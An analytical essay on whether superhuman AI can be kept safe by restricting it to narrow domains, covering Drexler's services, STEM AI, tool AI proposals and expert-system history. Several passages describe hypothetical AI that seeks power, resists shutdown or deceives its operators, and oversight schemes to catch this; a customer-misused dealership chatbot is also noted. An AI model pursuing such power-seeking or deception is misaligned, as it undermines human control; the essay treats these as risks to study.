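# Keeping superhuman AI narrow: specialists, generalists and domain restriction as a safety boundary

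## What does it mean for a superhuman AI to be narrow?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is narrow when it is competent in only one domain, however strong it is there. Stockfish, a free chess program that outplays every human, is narrow because it only picks chess moves. A general model is one that learned from broad data and performs many kinds of task, including some it wasn't specifically trained for. ChatGPT, the chatbot from the American company OpenAI, runs on general models. Developers built narrow systems for most of the field's history, but in recent years they have moved toward general ones. Some researchers now want to keep the most powerful systems narrow on purpose, hoping they will be easier to control. Judging that idea requires care with the word "narrow", because people apply it to systems that are limited in very different ways.

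### Range, strength and autonomy

Narrowness describes only the range of tasks a system can do well. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rate AI systems on two separate scales. Performance, or depth, is how a system compares with people who have the relevant skill. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. The performance scale runs from "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) to "Superhuman" (better than everyone). They class Stockfish as superhuman and narrow, along with AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. They class ChatGPT, as of September 2023, as general but only "Emerging", and no general system ranked higher. Machines that are both superhuman and narrow are familiar. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical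 AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that computers have beaten people at arithmetic for decades.

A narrow system can be passive or autonomous. Stockfish is passive. It receives a position, returns a move and stops. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates four systems from 0 to 5 on several dimensions, including generality and autonomy. ChatGPT-3.5 got 3 for generality and 2 for autonomy, since it waits for a person to ask it something. A Waymo self-driving car got 2 for generality and 4 for autonomy, the highest autonomy score of the four. The car can only drive, but it does so in real traffic, with nobody at the wheel and with consequences that nobody can reverse. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) locates the danger of advanced AI in the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, three properties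 that a system can have separately.

There is no natural unit for measuring an AI system's range. Morris and colleagues count AlphaFold as a system for a single task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists the later AlphaFold 3 among general-purpose systems, because models of this sort can be adapted to many jobs, such as predicting how proteins interact, finding where small molecules bind and designing cyclic peptides. Both classifications are reasonable, since AlphaFold is very narrow compared with the whole of human work but fairly broad within molecular biology. The field of work (chess, weather forecasting, medicine) is probably the sensible unit for a safety boundary, because people buy, license and supervise expertise by field.

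General models are not equally good at everything. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose scoring a system on ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing each score with those of a sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The resulting profile shows where the system is strong and weak, but a weakness in one faculty does not make a general model narrow.

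It is also harder to show that a system is narrow than to show that it is not general. Morris and colleagues note that finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot is enough to refute a claim of generality. A claim that a system is narrow covers everything outside its domain, which nobody can list in full.

### How developers make these systems

Almost all current AI systems are neural networks, which use very large sets of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the network does better on some numerical score. For a chess program, the score measures how well it plays chess. Training a general model starts with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. Because the collection touches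 on nearly every subject, the model learns something about nearly all of them.

Post-training then shapes the pretrained model for particular tasks, either by showing it examples of good answers or by rewarding good attempts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when the model is used, rather than from size alone. This matters for narrowness because developers can also use post-training to focus a general model on one field.

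Reinforcement learning trains a model by reward. The model makes an attempt, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from winning or losing in Go, checking the final answer in mathematics, or running tests on the code in programming. The method suits domains where a reliable score is easy to get, and it struggles where only an expert's slow judgement can tell a good answer from a bad one.

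Transfer is improvement in one domain caused by training in another, for example if practice with computer code made a model better at logic puzzles. Negative transfer is a loss in one domain caused by training in another. The amount of transfer matters for narrow AI because a developer who trains a system on only one domain gives up whatever training on other domains would have contributed.

Distillation means training one model, often a smaller one, on the outputs of another. A company could have a large general model answer a million questions about tax law and then train a small model on the answers. The small model might be competent at little besides tax, but its skill would still come from a general model that somebody had to build first. This complicates the hope that narrow systems could replace general ones altogether.

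A scaling law, finally, is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its computing power. One common form is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *L* is the error, *N* the number of weights, *D* the amount of training data, and *E* the error that remains however large the other two become. Researchers estimate the constants from smaller training runs and extrapolate. If α is 0.3, doubling the size of the model shrinks the middle term by about a fifth, so progress is steady but each step costs more than the last. The final term is the one to watch for a narrow system. If a field has produced only so much data, *D* stops growing, and a bigger network cannot make up for it.

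### Three things that people call narrow

A domain-trained system has learned only from data in its own domain. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned from professional games and from playing against itself. Its weights contain nothing about French or chemistry, so no request can draw out those abilities without retraining the network.

An adapted model is a general model with further training for one domain. Google made Med-PaLM 2 in 2023 by further training PaLM 2, a general language model, on medical questions and answers. This tuning adds skill and emphasis in the domain, but an adapted model usually keeps much of its general ability, so calling it narrow describes what its makers intend it for.

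A scope-limited product is a general or adapted model confined to one subject by the instructions, filters or interface around it. In December 2023, visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, discovered that its sales assistant, which ran on ChatGPT, would also write computer code. The dealer used the model for a narrow purpose, but Morris and colleagues hold that a system should be judged by its potential rather than its deployment, and by that standard the assistant was never narrow.

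Packaging still matters, and it works in both directions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same underlying model can have a very different profile once someone gives it other tools or puts it in another environment. Burnell and colleagues go further and recommend testing the whole system, built-in tools included, because a test of the bare model would not show how the product performs in use. They concede the oddity in this, which is like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. For a domain restriction both views are necessary. The whole system is what can do harm today, and the model underneath is what remains when somebody strips the packaging off. (Lawmakers, who need a line that a court can apply, draw it differently again.)

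### Why superhuman skill does not imply generality

We can reasonably infer that a person who plays brilliant chess is clever in other ways, because nobody is born knowing chess and a strong player must have learned it with abilities that would serve for other things. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that the same inference fails for machines, because a developer can give a machine skill without any such abilities, for example by writing the knowledge in by hand. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but in Chollet's account neither the machine nor what its builders had learned was useful for anything beyond similar board games.

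The other way is to supply unlimited training data. Chollet imagines a program that is little more than a lookup table, storing a vast number of situations with a suitable action for each. In a new situation, it retrieves the action for the most similar stored one. With enough samples, this program could master any video game for which its developers can generate data at will, but it would learn nothing usable elsewhere. His real example is OpenAI Five, a program that trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found strategies that reliably defeated it.

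Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks not known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. His formal scheme separates the learner from what it produces. The procedure that trains a game-playing network is the "intelligent system", and the finished network is a "skill program", its frozen product. Generality comes in degrees and is always relative to some range of tasks. Even people are general only in a limited sense. They easily find short routes between a handful of points but do badly when asked for the longest one.

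Chess and Go systems show that skill is possible without generality, which is encouraging for the idea of narrow superhuman AI. But both games have fixed rules, and developers can generate as much data as they want. For driving, by contrast, Chollet cites a finding that 30 million recorded situations were too few to teach a network by imitation alone. A system needs some capacity to adapt if its domain keeps producing situations nobody foresaw, and it is an open question how much of that capacity a developer can add before the system stops being narrow.

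In 2019 Chollet judged the neural networks of the day to be close to lookup tables, but allowed that later methods might do better, and they have. He designed a series of puzzle tests, called ARC, to measure how well a system adapts to unfamiliar problems. The current version, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system in small games without telling it the rules or the goal (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored poorly on these games even after proving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Much of the trouble turned out to lie outside the model, so this is a less clear case of skill without adaptability than it looks. OpenAI tripled the model's score by letting it keep its earlier reasoning and by condensing long histories (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

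The next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard harness of the foundation that runs the test, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that feeds a model information and carries out its actions. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. By December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%, again with a special set-up. So the strongest general models can now pick up unfamiliar skills, at least of this kind, which domain-trained systems like AlphaGo cannot. The 37-point gap also matters for restricting models, because an ability that seems to be missing may appear when somebody changes the software around the model.

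### Three tests for a narrow system

A proposal to rely on narrow superhuman systems has to survive three tests, and passing one of them is no evidence about the others.

Whether a narrow system stays competitive depends on how it compares with the best general model available at the time. A system can be better than every human expert and still have no users if a general model does the same work more accurately, faster or more cheaply. A scope-limited product can keep up easily because it is a general model underneath, but a domain-trained system has to match the general model while learning only from its own domain.

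Whether the restriction holds depends on where the limit lies and who is trying to get past it. A customer can reword a request, an owner can attach new tools, and anyone who holds the weights can train them further. A customer cannot get AlphaGo to work outside its domain, but customers did get the Chevrolet dealer's assistant to do so. With adapted models the answer is uncertain, because they keep their general ability and it is unclear how hard that ability is to reach.

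Even a perfect boundary around a system's domain does not make the system safe inside it. Morris and colleagues note that a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning may be dangerous, and a strictly narrow chemistry system would have that combination by design. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think that highly specialised agents can cause serious harm in their own field but are unlikely to cause it across many sectors at once. That seems right for Go and driving, but it is much less clear for biology, where a pathogen designed with a narrow system's help would spread well beyond the laboratory.

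## Why do some researchers want to keep powerful AI narrow?

Most of these researchers worry about agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by taking actions and using tools. Suppose a company builds an agent that is better than people at nearly everything, including AI research, and gives it a goal with no natural end, such as making as much money as possible. Almost any such goal is easier to reach with more computing power, more influence and nobody able to switch the agent off. A capable planner would therefore tend to secure all three, whatever its makers intended. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans, and superintelligence is AI far beyond that level.

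The scenario requires a single system with broad knowledge, long-range planning and freedom to act. Removing any one of these might prevent it, so proposals that sound alike can restrict quite different things. Several well-known arguments for "narrow" or "tool" AI have little to do with domains.

### Many bounded services

Drexler (2019) gives the most detailed alternative to the single agent in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Eric Drexler is an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, where he argued for factories that build with atomic precision rather than machines that copy themselves. His AI proposal similarly replaces the self-improving machine with something more like an industry, a parallel that Ngo (2019) points out in *Comments on CAIS*.

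A service, in Drexler's sense, delivers a bounded result using bounded resources and time. Translating a document and designing an aircraft part are both services. Some services would coordinate other services, and some would develop new ones, taking over much of AI research. Together they could eventually do whatever a general agent could do, which is why Drexler calls them "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS). No single component would need open-ended goals or the ability to rewrite itself.

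Drexler restricts an AI's task and says explicitly that this doesn't require restricting its knowledge. A very good translator, for example, has to know about sport, chemistry and human motives. He describes a Google translation system that handled twelve language pairs with a single network. Its internal representations of a sentence depended mostly on the meaning and much less on the language, but the system still only took in text and put out text.

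Drexler argues that efficiency would keep a system with that much knowledge on its task, because optimised components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". Engineers who optimise hard for one purpose strip out whatever doesn't serve it, which is why a race car can't carry a load of passengers. If training penalises an AI system for the computing power it uses, strong optimisation likewise removes abilities unrelated to its task. The same pressure works against planning across domains, since a chip-design service doesn't design better chips by modelling the politics of the company that owns it.

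Efficiency keeps a system narrow only if its task has limits in space, time and scope, and if the system is penalized for unused ability. Drexler wrote in 2019 that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. People now get translations from general models that will also plan a route, because the developer pays for the breadth once and sells it to customers with thousands of different needs. Drexler says that developers could set the penalty themselves, above the real cost of computing, to shape a system. That seems right, but it makes narrowness a safety measure that somebody has to pay for, rather than the free by-product of good engineering it was in the original argument.

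### Leaving people out of the training data

A firmer method is to withhold information altogether. Drexler points out that nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from knowing physics but no language, and that a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages.

STEM AI, which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described in 2020, takes this idea furthest. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it was modelling nothing else. Leaving out people matters most, because a system with no model of human behaviour would be much less able to trick its operators. Hubinger also suspects that modelling an agent, such as a human, makes a system more likely to become an agent itself. STEM AI is the only main proposal that restricts the domain in the strict sense,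 since it calls for a domain-trained system.

Hubinger himself thought that the best possible STEM system, at the limit of training, would probably still have aims that conflicted with ours. The sandbox is not enough to prevent this, because a system that works only on engineering problems could build another AI without that restriction. He proposed either stopping the network from running its own internal search for ways to reach a goal, or making sure that any such search looked no further than the immediate step. Both techniques are separate from the domain restriction, which only makes them easier to enforce by keeping knowledge of people out of the system. The restriction therefore contributes less to safety than the proposal's name suggests.

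The data would also be a problem. Drexler's physics example works because it contains no language, but most scientific knowledge is in papers and textbooks, which people wrote to convince other people. A model trained on them would learn something about their authors. Developers could keep only equations, measurements and formal proofs, but they would lose much of the scientific record.

Drexler's and Hubinger's proposals conflict on this point. Drexler wants developers to train models on news, fiction, law and advice columns, so that these models can predict which actions people would approve of and flag the plans of other systems. STEM AI rules out such training. Drexler shares part of the worry, since he considers some human-like skills more hazardous than theorem proving. He mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to form supportive emotional relationships with users and to make conversations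 last as long as possible. Whether knowledge of people makes AI safer probably depends on which component has it, because one that only rates plans has far fewer chances to exploit that knowledge than one that talks to customers all day.

### Smaller parts are easier to test

A chess program's input is always a chess position, so its makers can test it on a representative sample of the positions it will be given. Nobody can do that for a general model, because its users may ask it anything.

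Drexler hopes to keep this advantage while building something much broader. Each released version of a service can be fixed software that no longer learns, and developers can test it alone before combining it with others. They can also have several services propose answers and others look for faults. If the critics have different training and receive different information, a deceptive answer gets through only if all of them go along with it. Operators can also monitor the traffic between services. A system that organises food production has good reason to consult a service on food preparation, but an operator should investigate if it consults one on making neurotoxins.

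Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the report with Drexler several times, sums up his objections as a dilemma. It is harder to ensure that a service is safe as it becomes more powerful, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Testing works best on weak services, which need the most combining, and testing them individually reveals little about how the combination will behave. Drexler accepts that some arrangements of stable components could cause unexpected problems, and relies on developers to notice and avoid those designs. Engineering normally proceeds this way, and the approach is reasonable as long as the early failures are small.

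Others want guarantees. In the chapter *Engineering the future* of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre says a guarantee should give the probability of something happening and a reason to believe that number. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) compares AI with other industries, where regulators expect jet engines to fail less than once in a million hours and put the acceptable risk of a reactor meltdown below one in a million per year. For an AI system, the reason to believe the number might be a mathematical proof, for instance that an operator can always shut the program down. Aguirre says programmers can already prove simple properties of quite short programs, and that proof-writing AI may extend this to much longer ones.

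One reader of Tegmark's post doubted that proof could do this. Proving that software threatens nothing in the outside world would require ruling out every indirect effect it might have, and nobody knows how to list them. Showing that a system is narrow is difficult for the same reason. The reader mentioned a bet about locks, which are much simpler than superhuman AI systems. The bet, due to resolve in 2027, is on whether formal proof can produce a lock design that nobody can open illegitimately.

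### Restricting agency is different from restricting the domain

Aguirre fears autonomy, generality and intelligence only in combination, so his proposal restricts only systems that have all three. The least problematic systems have just one, such as a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) or AlphaGo (highly capable). Systems with two are acceptable in principle but need serious effort to manage. Aguirre notes that a tool need not be safe, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. He would even allow a smart general "oracle" that answers questions and takes no action, even though it is not narrow. He also allows composite systems, much like Drexler's services, that are general and highly capable as a whole, provided that no component comes close to AGI and people can follow what the parts are doing.

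Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), relies even less on the idea of a domain. He argues against the view, which he attributes to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and others, that democracies should race to build powerful AI before China does. Tegmark thinks both sides would lose such a race because nobody knows how to control AGI. He proposes that countries develop "tool AI" as fast as they can, and defines it as AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals. His examples include self-driving cars, which act on their own for hours at a time.

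A reader asked Tegmark about arguments that tool AI isn't safer than other AI. Tegmark answered that he had defined tool AI as controllable, so a system without a quantitative guarantee of control would not qualify, and its maker could not release it. The reader replied that most people take a tool to be something like a hammer, which does nothing by itself, and that Tegmark's version looked like a new name for safe AI. I think the reader is right about the name, although the policy is coherent without it. The policy puts the burden of proof on the company, as drug regulation does, but it gives no reason to expect narrow systems in particular to pass.

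Another objection was that people could use a tool they control to build something they can't control. The reader who raised this thought a benign superassistant was "one query away from outputting world-ending code". Tegmark agreed that reasonable standards would ban fully unrestricted superassistants and allow more limited ones. The limits would have to restrict the subjects the assistant will help with, because controlling a system's actions doesn't stop somebody else from acting on its dangerous answers.

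A limit on agency also has to survive the convenience of removing it. Drexler expects people to hand over fast tactical decisions, in financial markets and on battlefields, but to keep the strategic ones, where the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people have time to evaluate the advice. Ngo asks what happens when a chief executive can no longer improve on the AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it. The company then has no reason to keep the executive. Its separate narrow systems merge into one that makes decisions and takes actions, perhaps with a goal like maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. (The essayist Gwern Branwen makes the general form of the argument, that tools face economic pressure to become agents.)

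One defence of Drexler is that a human check need not slow a company down much if the AI does most of the thinking. Ngo answered that the human would then resemble a board of directors overseeing an AI chief executive, ready to stop it. That seems a fair description of where the pressure for speed leads. Boards sometimes dismiss chief executives, but they depend heavily on what those executives tell them.

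### What the proposals assume about competition

Drexler's plan works only if services are at least as good as a unified agent, because nothing else in it stops people from building one. He argues that buyers want a car driven or a patient treated, and that no single job requires every ability. Services could meet those demands without the extra difficulty of combining every ability in one self-modifying agent. But he admits that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Good services would make AGI easier to build, and he expects somebody to build it unless others actively prevent them.

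Ngo doubts that the work can be divided neatly among separate services. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on wide background knowledge. He cannot see how to split that between a service that understands ideas and another that writes essays. Designers could insist on interfaces that people understand, but on many tasks, networks that learn their own internal structure already outperform those with structures designed by people. And if many services need the same abilities, building them once, in a single system that can pick up new tasks quickly, would be more efficient.

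Drexler replies that a unified agent looks simpler only because its workings are hidden. Some mechanism must connect the agent's abilities, and engineers could use the same mechanism to connect services. He also expects few useful links between subjects such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek, so little would be lost by keeping them apart. His reply shows that services could in principle match an agent, but it weakens the case for their safety, because the more freely services share their internal representations, the harder it is to tell what a given component doesn't know. Experiments on transfer between subjects can test his claim that useful links are few.

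Ngo did think it plausible that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI, and that a world of services was much less likely to end in catastrophe. He mainly disagreed about how long such a world would last.

Hubinger considered competitiveness one of the biggest obstacles for STEM AI. Whether it can compete depends on what people want advanced AI for. If they want new medicines and materials, a system confined to science might be an acceptable substitute for a general one, and could be more profitable than any other form of AI. But one important use of an advanced AI is to help make the next one safe, and a system that knows nothing about people can't help align AI with what people want. STEM AI could therefore speed up technology, including the development of more dangerous AI, without matching progress in controlling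 it. Hubinger suggested using it for projects that might help indirectly, such as emulating a human brain in software, but was unsure that this would work.

Aguirre and Tegmark would use the law to keep tool AI's most dangerous rivals off the market, so tool AI wouldn't have to outcompete them. Aguirre wants caps on computing power and strict liability for developers, while Tegmark relies on national safety standards that each country would adopt out of self-interest. Both still argue that the sacrifice would be small. Aguirre writes that we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist because we already have nuclear physicists and can give them better tools. He accepts that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He also concedes that narrow systems may have exploitable weaknesses at the edges of their domains. He answers "a clear...maybe" to whether people could manage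 such powerful tools, provided the tools stay comparable to the best systems of March 2025. General models that prove open mathematical conjectures already exceed that level.

A reader commenting on Tegmark's post asked where o1 would fit. OpenAI had just released the model, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Nobody could give a confident quantitative guarantee for o1, let alone its successors, so a strict standard would have meant abandoning what was then the most promising line of development. The question gets harder every year because, with each new general model, waiting means giving up more. Tegmark thinks waiting is worthwhile even if it takes a couple of decades, because the alternative may be a permanent loss of control. People who think that risk is much lower will disagree.

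### A superintelligence for medicine

The proposal with the most money behind it comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. In November 2025 he announced a new team to pursue humanist superintelligence, which *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) presents as an answer to what kind of AI the world really wants. TelecomTalk quotes him contrasting it with AI "designed to beat all humans at all tasks". Humanist superintelligence would start from particular problems in society. His leading example is medical diagnosis, where he saw Microsoft's recent research as progress towards a "medical superintelligence".

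This proposal mainly restricts the AI's purpose. Suleyman defines humanist superintelligence as advanced AI that stays controllable, aligned and in the service of humanity, with people in control, and a very general system could fit that definition. Medicine is also an awkward domain for making AI safer by limiting its knowledge. A system that diagnoses patients has to understand what they say, what they leave out and what frightens them, and STEM AI would exclude that kind of knowledge. A medical system could still be safer than a general agent if doctors make the decisions and hospitals test it thoroughly, but that safety would come from the doctors and the tests.

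Microsoft also has a commercial reason to build general AI. Until shortly before Microsoft announced the team, its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and had capped the size of the models it could train (Fortune, 2025). Suleyman called this "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the team's aim as building safer, more human-centred frontier models, meaning models at the leading edge of general ability. It interpreted the move as a sign that Microsoft meant to catch up in the race to AGI. Microsoft can focus on medicine and still compete in that race, but a model built only for medicine would probably not be enough to win it.

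## What does the history of expert systems show?

Narrow AI systems have outperformed general ones before. In the 1950s and 1960s, many researchers looked for methods of reasoning that would work on any problem. The best-known result was the General Problem Solver of Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, a program that compared its current position with its goal and searched for a step that would reduce the difference. It could handle logic exercises and puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, which can be fully described in a few lines. Problems in chemistry and medicine have far more possible steps, and a method that contains no knowledge of the subject provides no way to choose which ones to try.

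The programs that succeeded at such work in the 1970s and 1980s were expert systems, which stored what specialists knew about one field, mostly as if-then rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, put the number of profitable ones at over a thousand. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had helped build the first of them, and Douglas Lenat was already working on something to replace them. The reasons these systems won, and later lost their lead, matter to anyone who expects narrow AI to compete today.

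### Knowledge in place of search

Feigenbaum's first expert system was DENDRAL, which he and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg started at Stanford in 1965. Chemists gave it the formula of an organic molecule and some laboratory measurements, and DENDRAL worked out how the atoms fitted together. A single formula can allow an enormous number of structures. For C₂₀H₄₃N, Lenat and Feigenbaum list how many structures remained as DENDRAL's builders added each kind of knowledge:

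| Knowledge added | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Geometry alone | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra (the masses of the molecule's fragments) | 1,284,792 |
| Basic chemical theory | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data | 1 |

Chemical theory eliminated only about a sixth of the remaining structures, and the NMR rules then eliminated all but one. This was partly because the NMR measurement supplied new facts about the molecule, but the program also needed working chemists to tell it how to interpret the measurement. The alternative was a blind search on a machine with 43 million processors, which Lenat and Feigenbaum suggested somebody might have by 1995.

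*Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) traced most of DENDRAL's power to its chemical knowledge. Feigenbaum later generalised this into the knowledge principle, which holds that a system performs a complex task well mainly because of the knowledge it contains about that domain. In Lenat and Feigenbaum's account, the principle also holds that only a small part of this knowledge can be made general enough to serve in other domains without losing most of its power.

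Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that for many useful jobs, a narrow system needed only 50 to 1,000 rules to reach the level of a typical practitioner, and as many again to get much of the way to the level of a top expert. Collecting those rules became a job in itself. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) described the "knowledge engineer", who applies the tools of AI research to problems that require an expert's knowledge.

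### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN, another Stanford program, advised doctors on serious infections. It had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) explains how the rules worked. Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so MYCIN attached a certainty factor to every statement, from −1 (disproved) through 0 (no evidence either way) to +1 (certain).

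One rule applies to an organism that is rod-shaped, grows in the presence of oxygen and is Gram-negative, which is a result from a dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups. Under the rule, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that such an organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. The expert who supplied the rule also supplied the 0.8.

Suppose MYCIN holds the three conditions with certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. It treats the whole premise as only as certain as its weakest part, 0.6. (If any condition had scored 0.2 or less, MYCIN would have counted it as false and dropped the rule.) It then multiplies by the strength of the rule:

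$$CF = 0.8 \times \min(1.0,\ 0.8,\ 0.6) = 0.48$$

Further evidence closes part of the remaining gap to certainty. If a conclusion stands at 0.48 and a second rule supports it at 0.5, the total becomes 0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74. MYCIN chose which rules to try by working backwards from a question, such as the identity of the organism, to the facts that would answer it. This procedure contained no medical knowledge, so developers were later able to remove the medical rules and use the remaining shell, EMYCIN, to build expert systems for other fields.

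Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. They gave identical written summaries to MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, two less senior doctors and a medical student, then added the treatment each patient had actually received to the resulting prescriptions. Eight outside experts rated every prescription without knowing who had written it or that one of the prescribers was a computer. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five specialists, 62.5% for the best specialist and 30% for the student. MYCIN and three of the specialists each chose drugs that would have worked against the actual germ in all ten cases.

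The gap between MYCIN and the best specialist was two ratings out of 80, so the program can fairly be said to have matched the specialists. The experts rejected a third of its advice partly because they disagreed with one another. In one case four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's choice as unacceptable. The test also favored a narrow system, because a physician had selected patients with meningitis beforehand and nobody gave MYCIN a patient with some other disease. Hospitals never adopted it for routine care.

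### XCON and the cost of upkeep

The expert system that persuaded businesses was built to handle computer orders. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker, let customers choose the parts of their machine from a long list. Some orders lacked an essential part, and others combined incompatible parts. Technical editors checked the orders by hand but could not keep up, and many attempts to automate their work had failed.

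John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University solved the problem with R1, which DEC renamed XCON. McDermott writes in *The Formative Years* that a typical system had about 90 components. R1 corrected and completed the order, then drew diagrams of how the parts fitted together. DEC's factories used it regularly from January 1980. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put the savings at $25 million a year, while course notes from the University of Auckland report that DEC claimed about $40 million, after spending many millions on the system.

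XCON was never finished. Stephen Polit, who worked on AI at DEC, writes in *R1 and Beyond* that it had about 750 rules when it was delivered, 1,000 about a year later and 2,500 by 1984. By 1987 it had 6,200, and DEC was changing roughly half of them every year. The company kept introducing new parts, and each one could affect rules about the old ones. XCON still did its job, but it had become so hard to change that DEC was rewriting it in a new programming language.

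Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's first maintenance team was mostly engineers with no expertise in AI, and no one on it knew the language XCON's rules were written in. The team needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over. When DEC added XSEL, a related system for its sales staff, the XCON team had no time to look after it, so the company had to train other people. It eventually set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. A company that relies on many narrow systems may have to pay for this kind of upkeep for each one.

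### What happened at the edge of the domain

DEC could afford the upkeep, but brittleness was harder to fix. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that expert systems were highly competent within their speciality but that their performance fell "precipitously" outside it. People also get worse outside their speciality, but more gradually, because they can fall back on general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar circuit can apply basic electronics, recall other products from the same manufacturer, or turn it off and on again.

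In one thought experiment, an expert system schedules machines on a factory floor. Its builders interviewed the factory's experts and copied their shortcuts, so the system represents only the few features of a milling machine that matter for scheduling. Then somebody accidentally drills a hole through the machine's base plate. A person sees at once that the machine can still mill large parts but that small ones might drop through the hole. The system contains nothing about base plates, holes or falling, so it can't adapt.

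No builder can list every fact that might matter. MYCIN used 65 parameters to describe patients, cultures and organisms, and Shortliffe called the idea that these covered everything clinically relevant "a dubious assumption at present".

Brittleness matters for safety because a system that is incompetent outside its field can still give answers there, and somebody may act on them. Expert systems were incompetent outside their fields, as a domain restriction intends, but this did not stop them from giving answers. Lenat and Feigenbaum's example is a program for skin diseases that might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. A narrow system therefore also needs a way to recognise that a case lies outside its domain, which takes some knowledge of what lies outside.

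Connecting expert systems didn't solve the problem either. Researchers had hoped that hundreds of large systems would combine as well as small packets of rules had combined within one system. But each system relied on its own simplifications, so even systems for related tasks clashed. The wider the domains, the more knowledge was needed as "glue" between the systems, until it amounted to most of what an ordinary adult knows. This is early support for Ngo's doubts about Drexler's network of services. Developers today could use a language model as the glue, and that might well work, but the network would then have a general model at its center.

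### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) set out to supply the general knowledge that expert systems lacked, in order to overcome both their brittleness and the labour of entering knowledge by hand. The argument, which Lenat and Feigenbaum named the breadth hypothesis, was that intelligent behaviour in unexpected situations requires very general knowledge and analogies with distant subjects. Understanding even simple language depends on general knowledge. For example, grammar alone can't show that "it" is probably the dog in "Mary saw a dog in the window and wanted it", but is the window if "wanted" is replaced with "smashed".

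Cyc's staff went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, recording mainly what the writer had assumed every reader knew. For instance, from a sentence about using coke to turn ore into metal, they would record that coke and ore must both be worth less than metal, and then that products are generally worth more than their materials. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected to need under a million entries, about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. After that, they expected the system to learn faster by reading than from people typing in entries, and later to make discoveries of its own.

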